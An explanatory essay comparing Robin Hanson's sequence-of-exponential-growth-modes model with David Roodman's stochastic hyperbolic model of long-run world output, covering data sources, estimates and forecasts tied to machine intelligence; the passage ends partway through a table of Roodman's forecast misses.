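# Two models of long-run economic growth: Hanson's exponential modes and Roodman's stochastic hyperbola

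## The long-run growth record and how it was estimated

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, but rough estimates suggest that ten thousand years ago a doubling took millennia. Researchers disagree about how growth sped up. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a few long eras of steady growth separated by jumps to much faster rates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). David Roodman, working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted one continuous acceleration with random shocks in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

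The difference between the models matters for AI forecasts because it changes how to interpret recent growth. If growth comes in jumps, decades of steady growth are normal within an era and give little warning of the next jump, which machines that replace most human labour might set off. If growth accelerates continuously, the fairly steady growth of recent generations is unusual. Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of a large further rise in output. Both men used estimates that reach back thousands of years before anyone collected economic statistics, so their results depend heavily on where those estimates came from.

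### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its doubling time, the number of years output takes to double at its current growth rate, is about 0.69 divided by that rate: 69 years at 1% a year, 23 years at 3%. Under exponential growth the doubling time never changes. Under hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the level of output, so doublings come faster and faster. One equation covers both cases:

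growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output (or population), s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. With B = 0, the growth rate stays at s. With B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and with B = 0.5 it grows about 1.4 times as fast. Some authors reserve the word "hyperbolic" for B = 1, but y reaches infinity in finite time for any B above 0.

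That property is visible in the solution. If output starts at y₀, then after t years

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

For positive B the bracket shrinks steadily towards zero, and a negative power of a number that approaches zero grows without limit. The bracket hits zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s × B), which is the same as 1 divided by (B × the starting growth rate). This is the explosion date. For an economy that starts out growing at 1% a year, the successive doublings look like this:

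| B | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | never |
| 0.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years | 21 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years | 100 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. When B is above 0, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100. When B is 0, every doubling takes equally long, and the total time has no limit. A small positive B only delays the explosion, so at B = 0.1 the same economy explodes after 1,000 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must fail at some point before the explosion date, but a good fit to the past does not show when.

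### A population doomsday and a theory to go with it

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers, applied this equation to human population in *Science* in November 1960. In Roodman's reconstruction of their reasoning, exponential growth requires no contact between people, since two isolated populations that each grow at 1% also grow at 1% when added together. But people copy one another's innovations, so a larger population might well grow faster than a smaller one. The three fitted the curve to 24 estimates spanning two thousand years, found B close to 1, and projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

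The day was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The date has now passed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, compared the formula with actual population and found that it held up until the 1990s. The formula had fit two thousand years of data well, but its projection succeeded for only roughly three decades. It went on to imply absurdly fast growth, with population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

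*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) later explained the pattern economically by combining two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows when people earn more than they need to subsist. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output, until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore ends up raising population rather than income per person. The second idea is that a technology costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, which everyone can then use, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Since technology determines how many people the land can feed, the growth rate of population is also proportional to population, which is the equation above with B = 1.

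Kremer estimated the exponent from the data and got four values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on how he weighted long intervals and on whether he ended the series in 1960 or 1980. He advised readers to treat these estimates with caution. He also ran a test that does not depend on the shape of the world population series. He compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500 and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster growth in technology and population.

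Kremer's theory is also consistent with the failure of the doomsday prediction. Once technology improves faster than population can respond, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. His figures show population growing at about 2% a year in the 1960s, and it now grows at about 1%. This slowdown is one reason to study output instead of population. Hanson argued that population was a fair proxy for human abilities in general while nearly everyone lived near subsistence, but that wealth has grown faster than population over the last century or two.

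### Building the series

Output is population multiplied by income per person, and for most of history both numbers are guesses. The Romans took censuses, but as Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out, nobody tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the 17th century.

The commonly used population figures for the earliest dates come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey, who estimated the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE onward, the standard source is an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Their totals after 200 BCE draw on records such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while Kremer notes that the earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. Rival series rarely disagree by more than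 30%, but Roodman recounts that their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, remarked that the agreement does not make the figures correct.

The main authority on income is the economic historian Angus Maddison, who eventually published world estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and a growing number of later dates. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that his population figures rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500, so they are not an independent check on the atlas.

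De Long extended an earlier version of Maddison's income series, which began in 1820, back to a million years ago. He found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed that this relationship also held in earlier times and used it to estimate incomes from population growth. He wrote of this method that, "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air." His reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), gives a fuller account. It argues that most people must have lived near subsistence, because a well-fed pre-industrial population can grow by about 2.5% a year, whereas humanity grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. It also cites skeletal evidence that pre-industrial men averaged about 63 inches in height,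 compared with 69 today.

The general poverty is hard to doubt, but the estimated rises and falls in income are less certain. Roodman objects that a relationship observed while humanity was escaping the Malthusian trap may not hold for the time when it was still trapped, and the figures Maddison later published for earlier dates partly support him. They show world income per head falling from $467 in year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and very little in the next five hundred.

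De Long also made a large adjustment for new kinds of goods, whose benefit ordinary statistics miss because they value past output at recent prices. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods unknown in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, and also published a version without the adjustment.

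### What Hanson and Roodman each fed into their models

Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold adjustment for new goods. He reports that world product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, which matches that series. Without the adjustment, world product grows only about 19-fold. The average doubling time is 19 years with the adjustment and 24 years without it. Growth in the industrial era therefore looks faster relative to earlier eras in Hanson's data than it would under conventional accounting.

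Roodman leaves out the adjustment, arguing that goods also improved in quality and variety between 800 and 1800 and nobody can say by how much. His objection seems right, since a correction applied to only one side of 1800 is bound to exaggerate the break there. But the acceleration appears even without the adjustment. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used De Long's unadjusted figures and still found growth rates spanning five orders of magnitude, with a pattern equivalent to a B of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. It also found that growth fell well behind that pattern during the 20th century.

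The two datasets differ most in the remote past. Hanson's has 54 points and begins in 2 million BCE. He dismissed Deevey's numbers as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with two others. One was about ten thousand people around 2 million BCE, which John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence. The other was half a million around 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found problems with both. Genetic evidence of this kind measures the breeding population from which living people descend, and many more people may have been alive. Weiss's figure appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and density he gives multiply to 9.65 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily accepted that there was probably an error. Roodman went back to Deevey's numbers, more because nothing had clearly improved on them than because he was confident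 in them.

Roodman also relies much less on that period. His preferred estimates cover 10,000 BCE to 2019. He starts there partly because language, which arose some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how technology accumulates. For income he uses Maddison's figures from year 1 and a flat subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption makes income per head dip between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death is thought to have made surviving Europeans richer in that period. He gives old observations less weight, using published error ranges that widen from 1% for the year 2000 to 75% for year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones.

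### How far the numbers can be trusted

Down-weighting a bad number reduces its influence without correcting it, and some of these numbers may be very bad. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced the seven population figures in Kremer's table for 10,000 to 400 BCE to their origin and concluded that they all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Hanson got these figures through De Long, and Roodman uses the same atlas, so both models rely on the same weak data for most of the farming era.

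Kremer argued that random errors tend to hide an acceleration. An undercount at one date makes the population look small and its subsequent growth look fast, whereas his theory predicts that smaller populations grow more slowly. He also argued that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind when they filled the gaps in their data, it was that population plateaued between great inventions. Both points are fair, but they show only that the errors need not favour his theory, and they do not supply the missing information. When Garfinkel estimated the exponent on population data up to 1700, his confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth. He also examined newer archaeological datasets, including population curves inferred from radiocarbon dates. The best-grounded ones were at least slightly hard to reconcile with a growth rate proportional to population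 size, though he put the chance that the radiocarbon evidence is close to useless for this purpose at about one in three.

The largest contrasts in growth rates survive these problems. Kremer has population growing by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE and by 0.037% a year from then to year 1, a fifty-fold difference that no plausible miscount removes. Acceleration within the farming era is far more sensitive to error, and that is the period in which continuous acceleration and steady growth should look different. A commenter whom Garfinkel addresses as Paul, evidently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, replied that an error of about 1.5 times in the year 1 population would be enough to matter. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year before year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the year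 1 population was instead 255 million, the rates become 0.042% before and 0.034% after. That change is well inside the 75% error range that Roodman adopts for that date, and it removes the acceleration. The commenter thought an error of two times or more was quite plausible and accepted that the figures from year 1 to 1500 could not support continuous acceleration. But he added that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of numerical evidence against it.

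## Hanson's model: a sequence of exponential modes

Hanson began by simply adding exponentials together. Suppose world product is the sum of a large part that grows slowly and a tiny part that grows fast. Total growth stays near the slow rate for a very long time, until the fast part catches up, and then it settles at the fast rate. He called each part a growth mode. Fitting his 54 data points well took four of them, and in the revision of May 2000 they looked like this:

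| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Three terms gave a visibly much worse fit. But Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode, which matches no era that historians recognise. It seemed to be there only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a plain sum allows, so the fit needed another mode between farming and industry.

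He therefore kept three modes and changed how they join. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, and Hanson used it to combine an old mode x with a new mode y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a sets how abruptly one mode takes over. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. As a rises, C gets closer to whichever mode is larger, and at infinity the switch is instant. As a falls towards zero, the transition stretches out without limit. Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the two modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 as a sign that they complement each other. Three modes need two joins, so he combined hunting with farming and then combined the result with industry. The May 2000 values are:

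| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over previous mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144-fold | 0.094 |

The sum of exponentials and the CES version each have eight free parameters. The sum has a size and a growth rate for each of four modes, while the CES version has them for three modes and adds two powers. The CES version fits the data only slightly better, with a total squared error 8.5% smaller. Hanson preferred it mainly because he could identify each of its modes.

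### How one mode takes over from another

The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a:

growth of C = (x^a × growth of x + y^a × growth of y) / (x^a + y^a)

A doubling time of 909 years means growth of 0.076% a year, and one of 6.3 years means 11%. Farming and industry have equal weight in 2020, so the economy grows at about 5.5% a year then and later approaches 11%. Hal Finney, a programmer who read a draft in March 2000, asked how a 6.3-year doubling time could be right when growth had been so much slower. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end.

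The length of a transition also follows from the formula. The ratio of the two weights, y^a / x^a, grows at a times the gap between the modes' growth rates. When the new mode's weight rises from a quarter to three quarters, this ratio grows ninefold, which takes 2.2 divided by the ratio's growth rate. For farming, that rate is 2.4 × 0.076%, or 0.18% a year, so the transition takes about 1,200 years. For industry, it is 0.094 × 10.9%, or 1.03% a year, so the transition takes about 214 years, from 1913 to 2127. The industrial transition is much shorter in years but more gradual relative to the speed of the new mode, lasting 34 industrial doubling times compared with 1.3 farming doubling times for the farming transition.

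Hanson thought the contrast made sense. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farm technology. He was less sure what the industrial mode was. A new mode should already be growing at its own fast rate, on a small scale, long before it affects the total. Scientific journals fit that description. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the new mode was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

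The 2020 crossing is harder to interpret. Finney asked whether agriculture really still produced more than industry, and Hanson answers in his paper that much of the non-farming economy must belong to the "old" mode. The formula makes even that reading difficult, because with a = 0.094, combined output at the crossing is 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times the output of either mode alone. So x and y cannot be two sectors whose output adds up to the total. The formula's growth path can be checked against the historical record, but the date when one term passes the other has no clear economic meaning.

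The online essay *Phase transitions and AGI* defends growth modes. In the discussion below it, the author attributes the late crossing to geography. Industry started in Britain and the Netherlands and reached other countries one after another, so the world total changed slowly even if each country changed fast. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that Britain grew by less than 1% a year when its industrial revolution began, while the fitted industrial mode grows by about 12% a year once compounded. World output has never sustained a rate close to that. The mode's 6.3-year doubling time is already an extrapolation, and Hanson's forecast of the next mode starts from it.

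### From past transitions to the next one

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the sizes of all jumps in growth rate come from the same distribution, so past jumps indicate how large the next might be. He had two jumps from the human economy and added a third by counting animal evolution as an earlier mode. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew 152 times faster. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three jumps (144, 152 and 246) gives the May 2000 forecast of a next doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks.

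He treated the amount of growth in each mode the same way, but the result depends on how one counts growth. One rule measures how far a mode raised world product above what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Hunting raised it by 8.9 doublings and farming by 7.6. Industry had already raised it by 9.2 by 2000, so by this rule the next mode was overdue. The other rule counts how many times a mode itself doubles while it is the largest. Industry became the largest only in 2020, and 7.6 more doublings of 6.3 years each would put the next mode at about 2067.

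| If industry lasts as long as | Growth added to world product | Doublings while largest |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 1996 | 2075 |
| Animal brains | 2072 | 2120 |

Hanson's forecast changed a great deal between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected the economy's doubling time to fall to between one month and four years within about 50 years. In March 2000, when he announced a revised draft in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he gave a doubling time of weeks. The abstract of the December 2000 revision gives "days, not years", although Hanson now wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. He also softened his conclusion. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but the later text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says it "could see" one.

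Most of the move from years to weeks seems to come from the change of formula, not from new evidence about the past. The sum of four exponentials has two small jumps, about 15-fold from farming to the unnamed mode and 4-fold from there to industry. Its forecasts in May 2000 were still 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, close to the 1998 range. The CES version merges the two small jumps into one large one and starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15.

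Both versions imply very little warning of the next transition. If it has the same power as the industrial one, it would also last about 34 of its own doubling times, or a year and a half at 2.3 weeks each. Hanson worked through a similar case in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), an essay that Finney circulated. In his example, world growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, and in 2041 it rises by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

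### What two or three transitions can support

Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World product grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the sum of exponentials and only 22-fold from the CES model he preferred. The CES forecast was low mainly because it put the industrial crossing at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years against 6.3, and he concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than timing. That seems right, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the check shows how well the models extend a transition already in the data, whereas his forecast of a new growth mode concerns one that has not begun.

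A harder test is to apply his rule to the industrial transition. Someone in 1700 who knew only the brain, hunting and farming rows would divide 909 years by the two earlier jumps and expect a new doubling time of about four to six years. That is close to the fitted 6.3, though much faster than any growth the world has yet seen. If farming lasted 8.9 doublings from 4856 BCE, as many as hunting did, the transition would come in about the year 3230, twelve centuries after the fitted crossing. Using the brain mode's number of doublings would put it thousands of years later still.

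The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is also narrower than three data points can justify. If the jumps, measured in doublings of the growth rate, are independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three days to eight weeks. The brain jump is questionable because it compares the size of an organ with the output of an economy, which Hanson noted are not directly comparable. Without it, the same calculation gives an interval from half the industrial growth rate to more than 60,000 times that rate, so the two remaining jumps cannot establish even that the next change would be a speed-up.

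The counts of doublings are no more certain. The figure of 8.9 doublings for hunting comes from the genetic estimate that Hanson chose over Deevey's figures, which give almost the same growth rate but fewer than five doublings by 25,000 BCE.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later post of his, raises the more basic objection that nobody has stated a rule for when a pattern across economic eras may be extended. It argues that science progresses by finding mechanisms, and that resemblance to the past is no substitute for one. A commenter, evidently Hanson, replied that the critic offered no other basis for estimating such rates. Cold Takes finds no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. Growth has twice sped up more than fiftyfold, on any of these fits, so a third such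 jump is not absurd, but the record gives little indication of its size and almost none of its date.

Hanson suggested two reasons why modes might follow one another. A new mode may work only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or technical level, or the chance of discovering one may rise with the number of people trying. Either would explain why faster growth did not start earlier, but would not show that a further mode exists. Hanson's forecast is explicitly conditional on there being one.

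### Where machine intelligence comes in

Hanson fitted the model using only dates and world product, with no measure of computing or AI. He brought in machine intelligence afterwards, when he asked what could make an economy double in weeks. In his 2004 essay, he argued that land and energy take a small share of spending, so even a spectacular new energy source would not change much. Labour takes about 70% of income, and the number of workers grows only as fast as people have children. Machines that could do nearly all human work would remove that limit, because factories could build as many as the economy could use.

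He had already put this argument into a separate growth model, which he announced in September 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that output depends on general technology, labour, computers and other capital. Each input has a share, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. He set the shares at 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 34.7% a year. While only humans can do the labour, steady growth is

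(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines can do it, labour's share moves over to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Falling computer prices now act on 27% of the economy instead of 2%, which raises the numerator. The denominator shrinks because the economy can now produce labour and reinvest in it, like any other capital. With both changes, world product doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people still insist on human workers for some services, leaving human labour with a share of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

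The model gives a mechanism for a jump in growth but does not support a jump as large as the one in the historical extrapolation. Its doubling time of eighteen months is more than thirty times the extrapolated 2.3 weeks. The result also depends heavily on the price of computers. If that price halved every four years instead of every two, the same equation would give growth of about 25% a year. Hanson deliberately chose cautious assumptions. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, growth can accelerate continually instead of settling at a steady rate, which is closer to Roodman's curve than to a new exponential mode.

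Finney spotted a tension with another of Hanson's papers. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that investment limits growth, and that even broadly useful technologies such as the computer take a long time to raise returns across the economy. He estimated that the change to fast growth was about a century and a half away and doubted that a single technology could bring it sooner. Finney asked how this fitted with a forecast in which brain simulations or some other computer technology would do that. The growth model avoids the problem by assuming that new machines are available for production as soon as someone pays for them.

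### Hanson's later forecasts

The 2004 essay gave the next growth mode a doubling time of 7 to 16 days and a start within about 70 years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy to double every week to month. He wrote that the next mode was either overdue or due by about 2075. He thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. The lower figure of 60 comes from using the observed doubling time of 15 years. But a 60-fold speedup from 15 years gives a doubling time of three months, so his range of a week to a month appears to start from the fitted doubling time of six years.

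By March 2023 the forecast was slower and much less definite about timing. In *AI Risk Again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected a transition "in the next few centuries" that would last roughly a decade. After that, the economy might double every few months or faster. He thought the most likely cause was an economy dominated by AI, whether through brain emulations or more alien systems, and noted that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months.

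*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later Overcoming Bias post by Hanson, considers whether growth might stop first. It assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the economy. Falling fertility makes population peak in about 30 years, and the economy then shrinks with it. If output halves every 60 years after the peak, all later innovation equals what an economy doubling every 24 years would achieve in 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives about 73 years' worth of progress before a pause that could last centuries. Cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause by replacing the missing people, but Hanson thought building it in time would be "quite a challenge".

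## Roodman's model: a hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman started from a weakness in the standard theory of growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s. In their model, an economy combines labour, capital and technology, and people save part of the output to build more capital. Capital alone cannot keep growth going, because each new machine adds less if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Lasting growth has to come from labour and technology, and the model's growth is steady because it assumes that both grow at constant rates. This assumption may cause little error over a few decades, but over ten thousand years output plainly affects how many people survive and how much they invent.

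### When every input depends on output

Roodman (2020) works through a small example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a non-technical companion to his paper. An economy starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes 1 unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, just as adding a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. By the same rule, the generation after that multiplies output by 49. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

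Roodman's paper treats the general case, including depreciation. When every input depends on output, steady growth requires the parameters to balance exactly. Otherwise the economy decays or explodes, and small differences can determine which. He simulated two economies that began with plentiful people and little of anything else. One started with 0.03117 units of technology, capital and skills and exploded around the year 1800, while the other started with 0.03107 and never escaped poverty.

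Growth can still explode if research becomes less productive as technology improves. In Roodman's example, the instability disappears only if each 1% improvement in technology cuts the yield of research spending by 9% or more. Roodman calculates a cut of about 3% from estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States between 1930 and 2015.

The argument is weaker on population. American output per head has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman finds no explanation of this as simple as the theory of acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers one. From about 1880, falling fertility in the richest countries meant that more output no longer brought more workers. Capital and technology could not produce accelerating growth by themselves, and growth settled at a rate where a rising number of researchers offset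 the increasing difficulty of research. Roodman's simulation still explodes with a mild version of the fertility effect, but he chose the size of that effect arbitrarily. If Davidson is right, the feedback that drove the historical acceleration stopped more than a century ago.

### One variable and its shocks

Near an explosion, all the inputs take off together and follow the same kind of hyperbolic path. Roodman therefore thought that a single variable, GWP, could stand in for the whole system. The date of the takeoff still depends on starting conditions that nobody can measure for 10,000 BCE, so he used random shocks to represent what he could not model. The result is a diffusion, a process that changes continuously under a predictable drift and random shocks:

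dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a tiny interval of time dt. The first term is reinvestment, which adds s × Y^B to the growth rate. This is the same scale effect that von Foerster fitted to population. The second term adds a constant growth rate δ, which is negative if productive capacity wears out. In the last term, dW is a fresh random shock at every instant. The size of the shocks is proportional to σ and to the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B).

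Roodman chose that form of shock because it makes the equation solvable. He defined a new variable, X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. It follows the equation

dX = (b × X + c) dt + √(2a × X) dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and economists use it to model interest rates. It turns a question about infinity into one about when a random path first hits zero, and Feller's solution gives the exact probability of that for any date.

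With output in billions of 1990 dollars, the preferred estimates are s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457. GWP in 2019 was 73,640, which makes X about 0.00206. The constant c is about −0.000072, and b × X is negligible by 2019, so X falls by about 0.000072 a year. At that rate, X reaches zero after roughly 28 years, in 2047.

The shock term is convenient, but it makes shocks much too large for the modern economy. As a share of output, a typical shock is σ × Y^(B/2), which rises as the economy grows. By Roodman's estimates, it was about 0.5% a year in 10,000 BCE and 10% a year in 2019. Yet in his data, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. He acknowledges that the term's fixed form may make economic history look more or less random than it was.

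### Why the shocks belong inside the equation

Kremer had fitted his growth equation by least squares, adding a separate error to the growth rate in each interval between observations. When growth depends on size, this method is inconsistent across intervals of different lengths. Suppose the equation and its error correctly describe five-year steps. A positive shock in the first five years raises output, which then raises growth in the next five, so the range of outcomes after ten years has a long upper tail. But least squares applies the same equation and error to a ten-year interval. The inconsistency matters because the intervals in Roodman's GWP series run from one year to thousands of years.

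A diffusion avoids this problem by defining the shocks over instants and letting them accumulate over any interval. Roodman compared his method with least squares on artificial histories that he generated from his own equation with B set to 0.552. The least-squares estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 and a small upward bias. His method reduced the standard deviation to 0.05 and removed the bias. He concedes that theory guaranteed this result, since his method was fitting the equation that had produced the data. The test shows how much precision the method adds if the equation is right.

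### The estimates

Roodman looked for the parameters that make the observed series most probable, calculating the probability of each observation given the one before it. The version of the paper he posted online in May 2026 is still dated June 2020 and has the same estimates, so it does not account for later growth.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion date (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
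| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48 years) |

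The choice between yearly and ten-yearly data moves the date by about two decades. Roodman argues that yearly figures pick up booms and recessions that soon reverse, which makes large economies look less likely to accelerate than they are. That is a fair reason to drop the yearly figures, but they are also the most accurate in the series, and he calls his preference for the ten-yearly data mild.

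When the model is fitted to data starting in 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950, it implies a 97.8% chance that humanity would never have taken off from its starting point. Roodman suggests that either people who are around to study the question must live in one of the rare histories that did take off, or the model leaves out too much. The second explanation seems more likely, because one equation with one variable has to cover a million years of near-stasis and a few thousand years of rapid growth, with no Malthusian mechanism to hold the early economy steady.

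Income per head fits worse still. From its level in 10,000 BCE, the fitted equation has a median explosion date of about 6800 BCE.

Roodman also checked whether errors in the ancient figures could have produced the result. He lowered every GWP figure by an amount that grew with its uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds, and the date moved only to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but the test doesn't cover an error in a single figure, such as the population in year 1, which can create or remove acceleration within the farming era.

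To compare his data with De Long's, which stop in 2000, Roodman also refitted the model to his preferred series without the later observations. The median explosion date was then 2031, so the nineteen additional years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047. De Long's data gave 2022.

### What a probability of 10^-69 means

In the preferred fit, the probability that output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 10^-69. It is so small because output avoids exploding only if growth turns negative and stays negative, and growth is negative on average only when output is so low that depreciation exceeds reinvestment. The estimated threshold is $69 million a year, the output of about 170,000 people living at subsistence, so random shocks would have to shrink the world economy about a million-fold to reach it.

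The equation leaves out every other way of avoiding infinity, such as a limit on energy, a fall in fertility, or a point at which useful inventions run out. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for uncertainty about the parameters but not about the structure of the model. For someone 99% sure of that structure, the chance of no explosion could still be as high as 1%, depending on what happens if the structure is wrong. That is 10^67 times the model's figure. Even if the structure is right, the model's figure is imprecise, because its standard error is almost fifty times the estimate.

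### Where the model misses

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because Roodman fitted the parameters to that same history and the simulated histories vary enormously. Of the twenty he plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE.

He also ran a stricter check, which calculates each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the one before. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another. The preferred fit passes the test for evenness, though with 35 observations the test could easily miss a problem. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007). The percentiles climb through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960.

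The pattern is sharper when Roodman predicts each observation using only earlier data. GWP in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the forecasts from 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 are at low percentiles.

Growth rates show how large the misses are. Putting actual output into the drift term gives the rate that the preferred estimates imply at the start of each period:

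| Period | Implied growth at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
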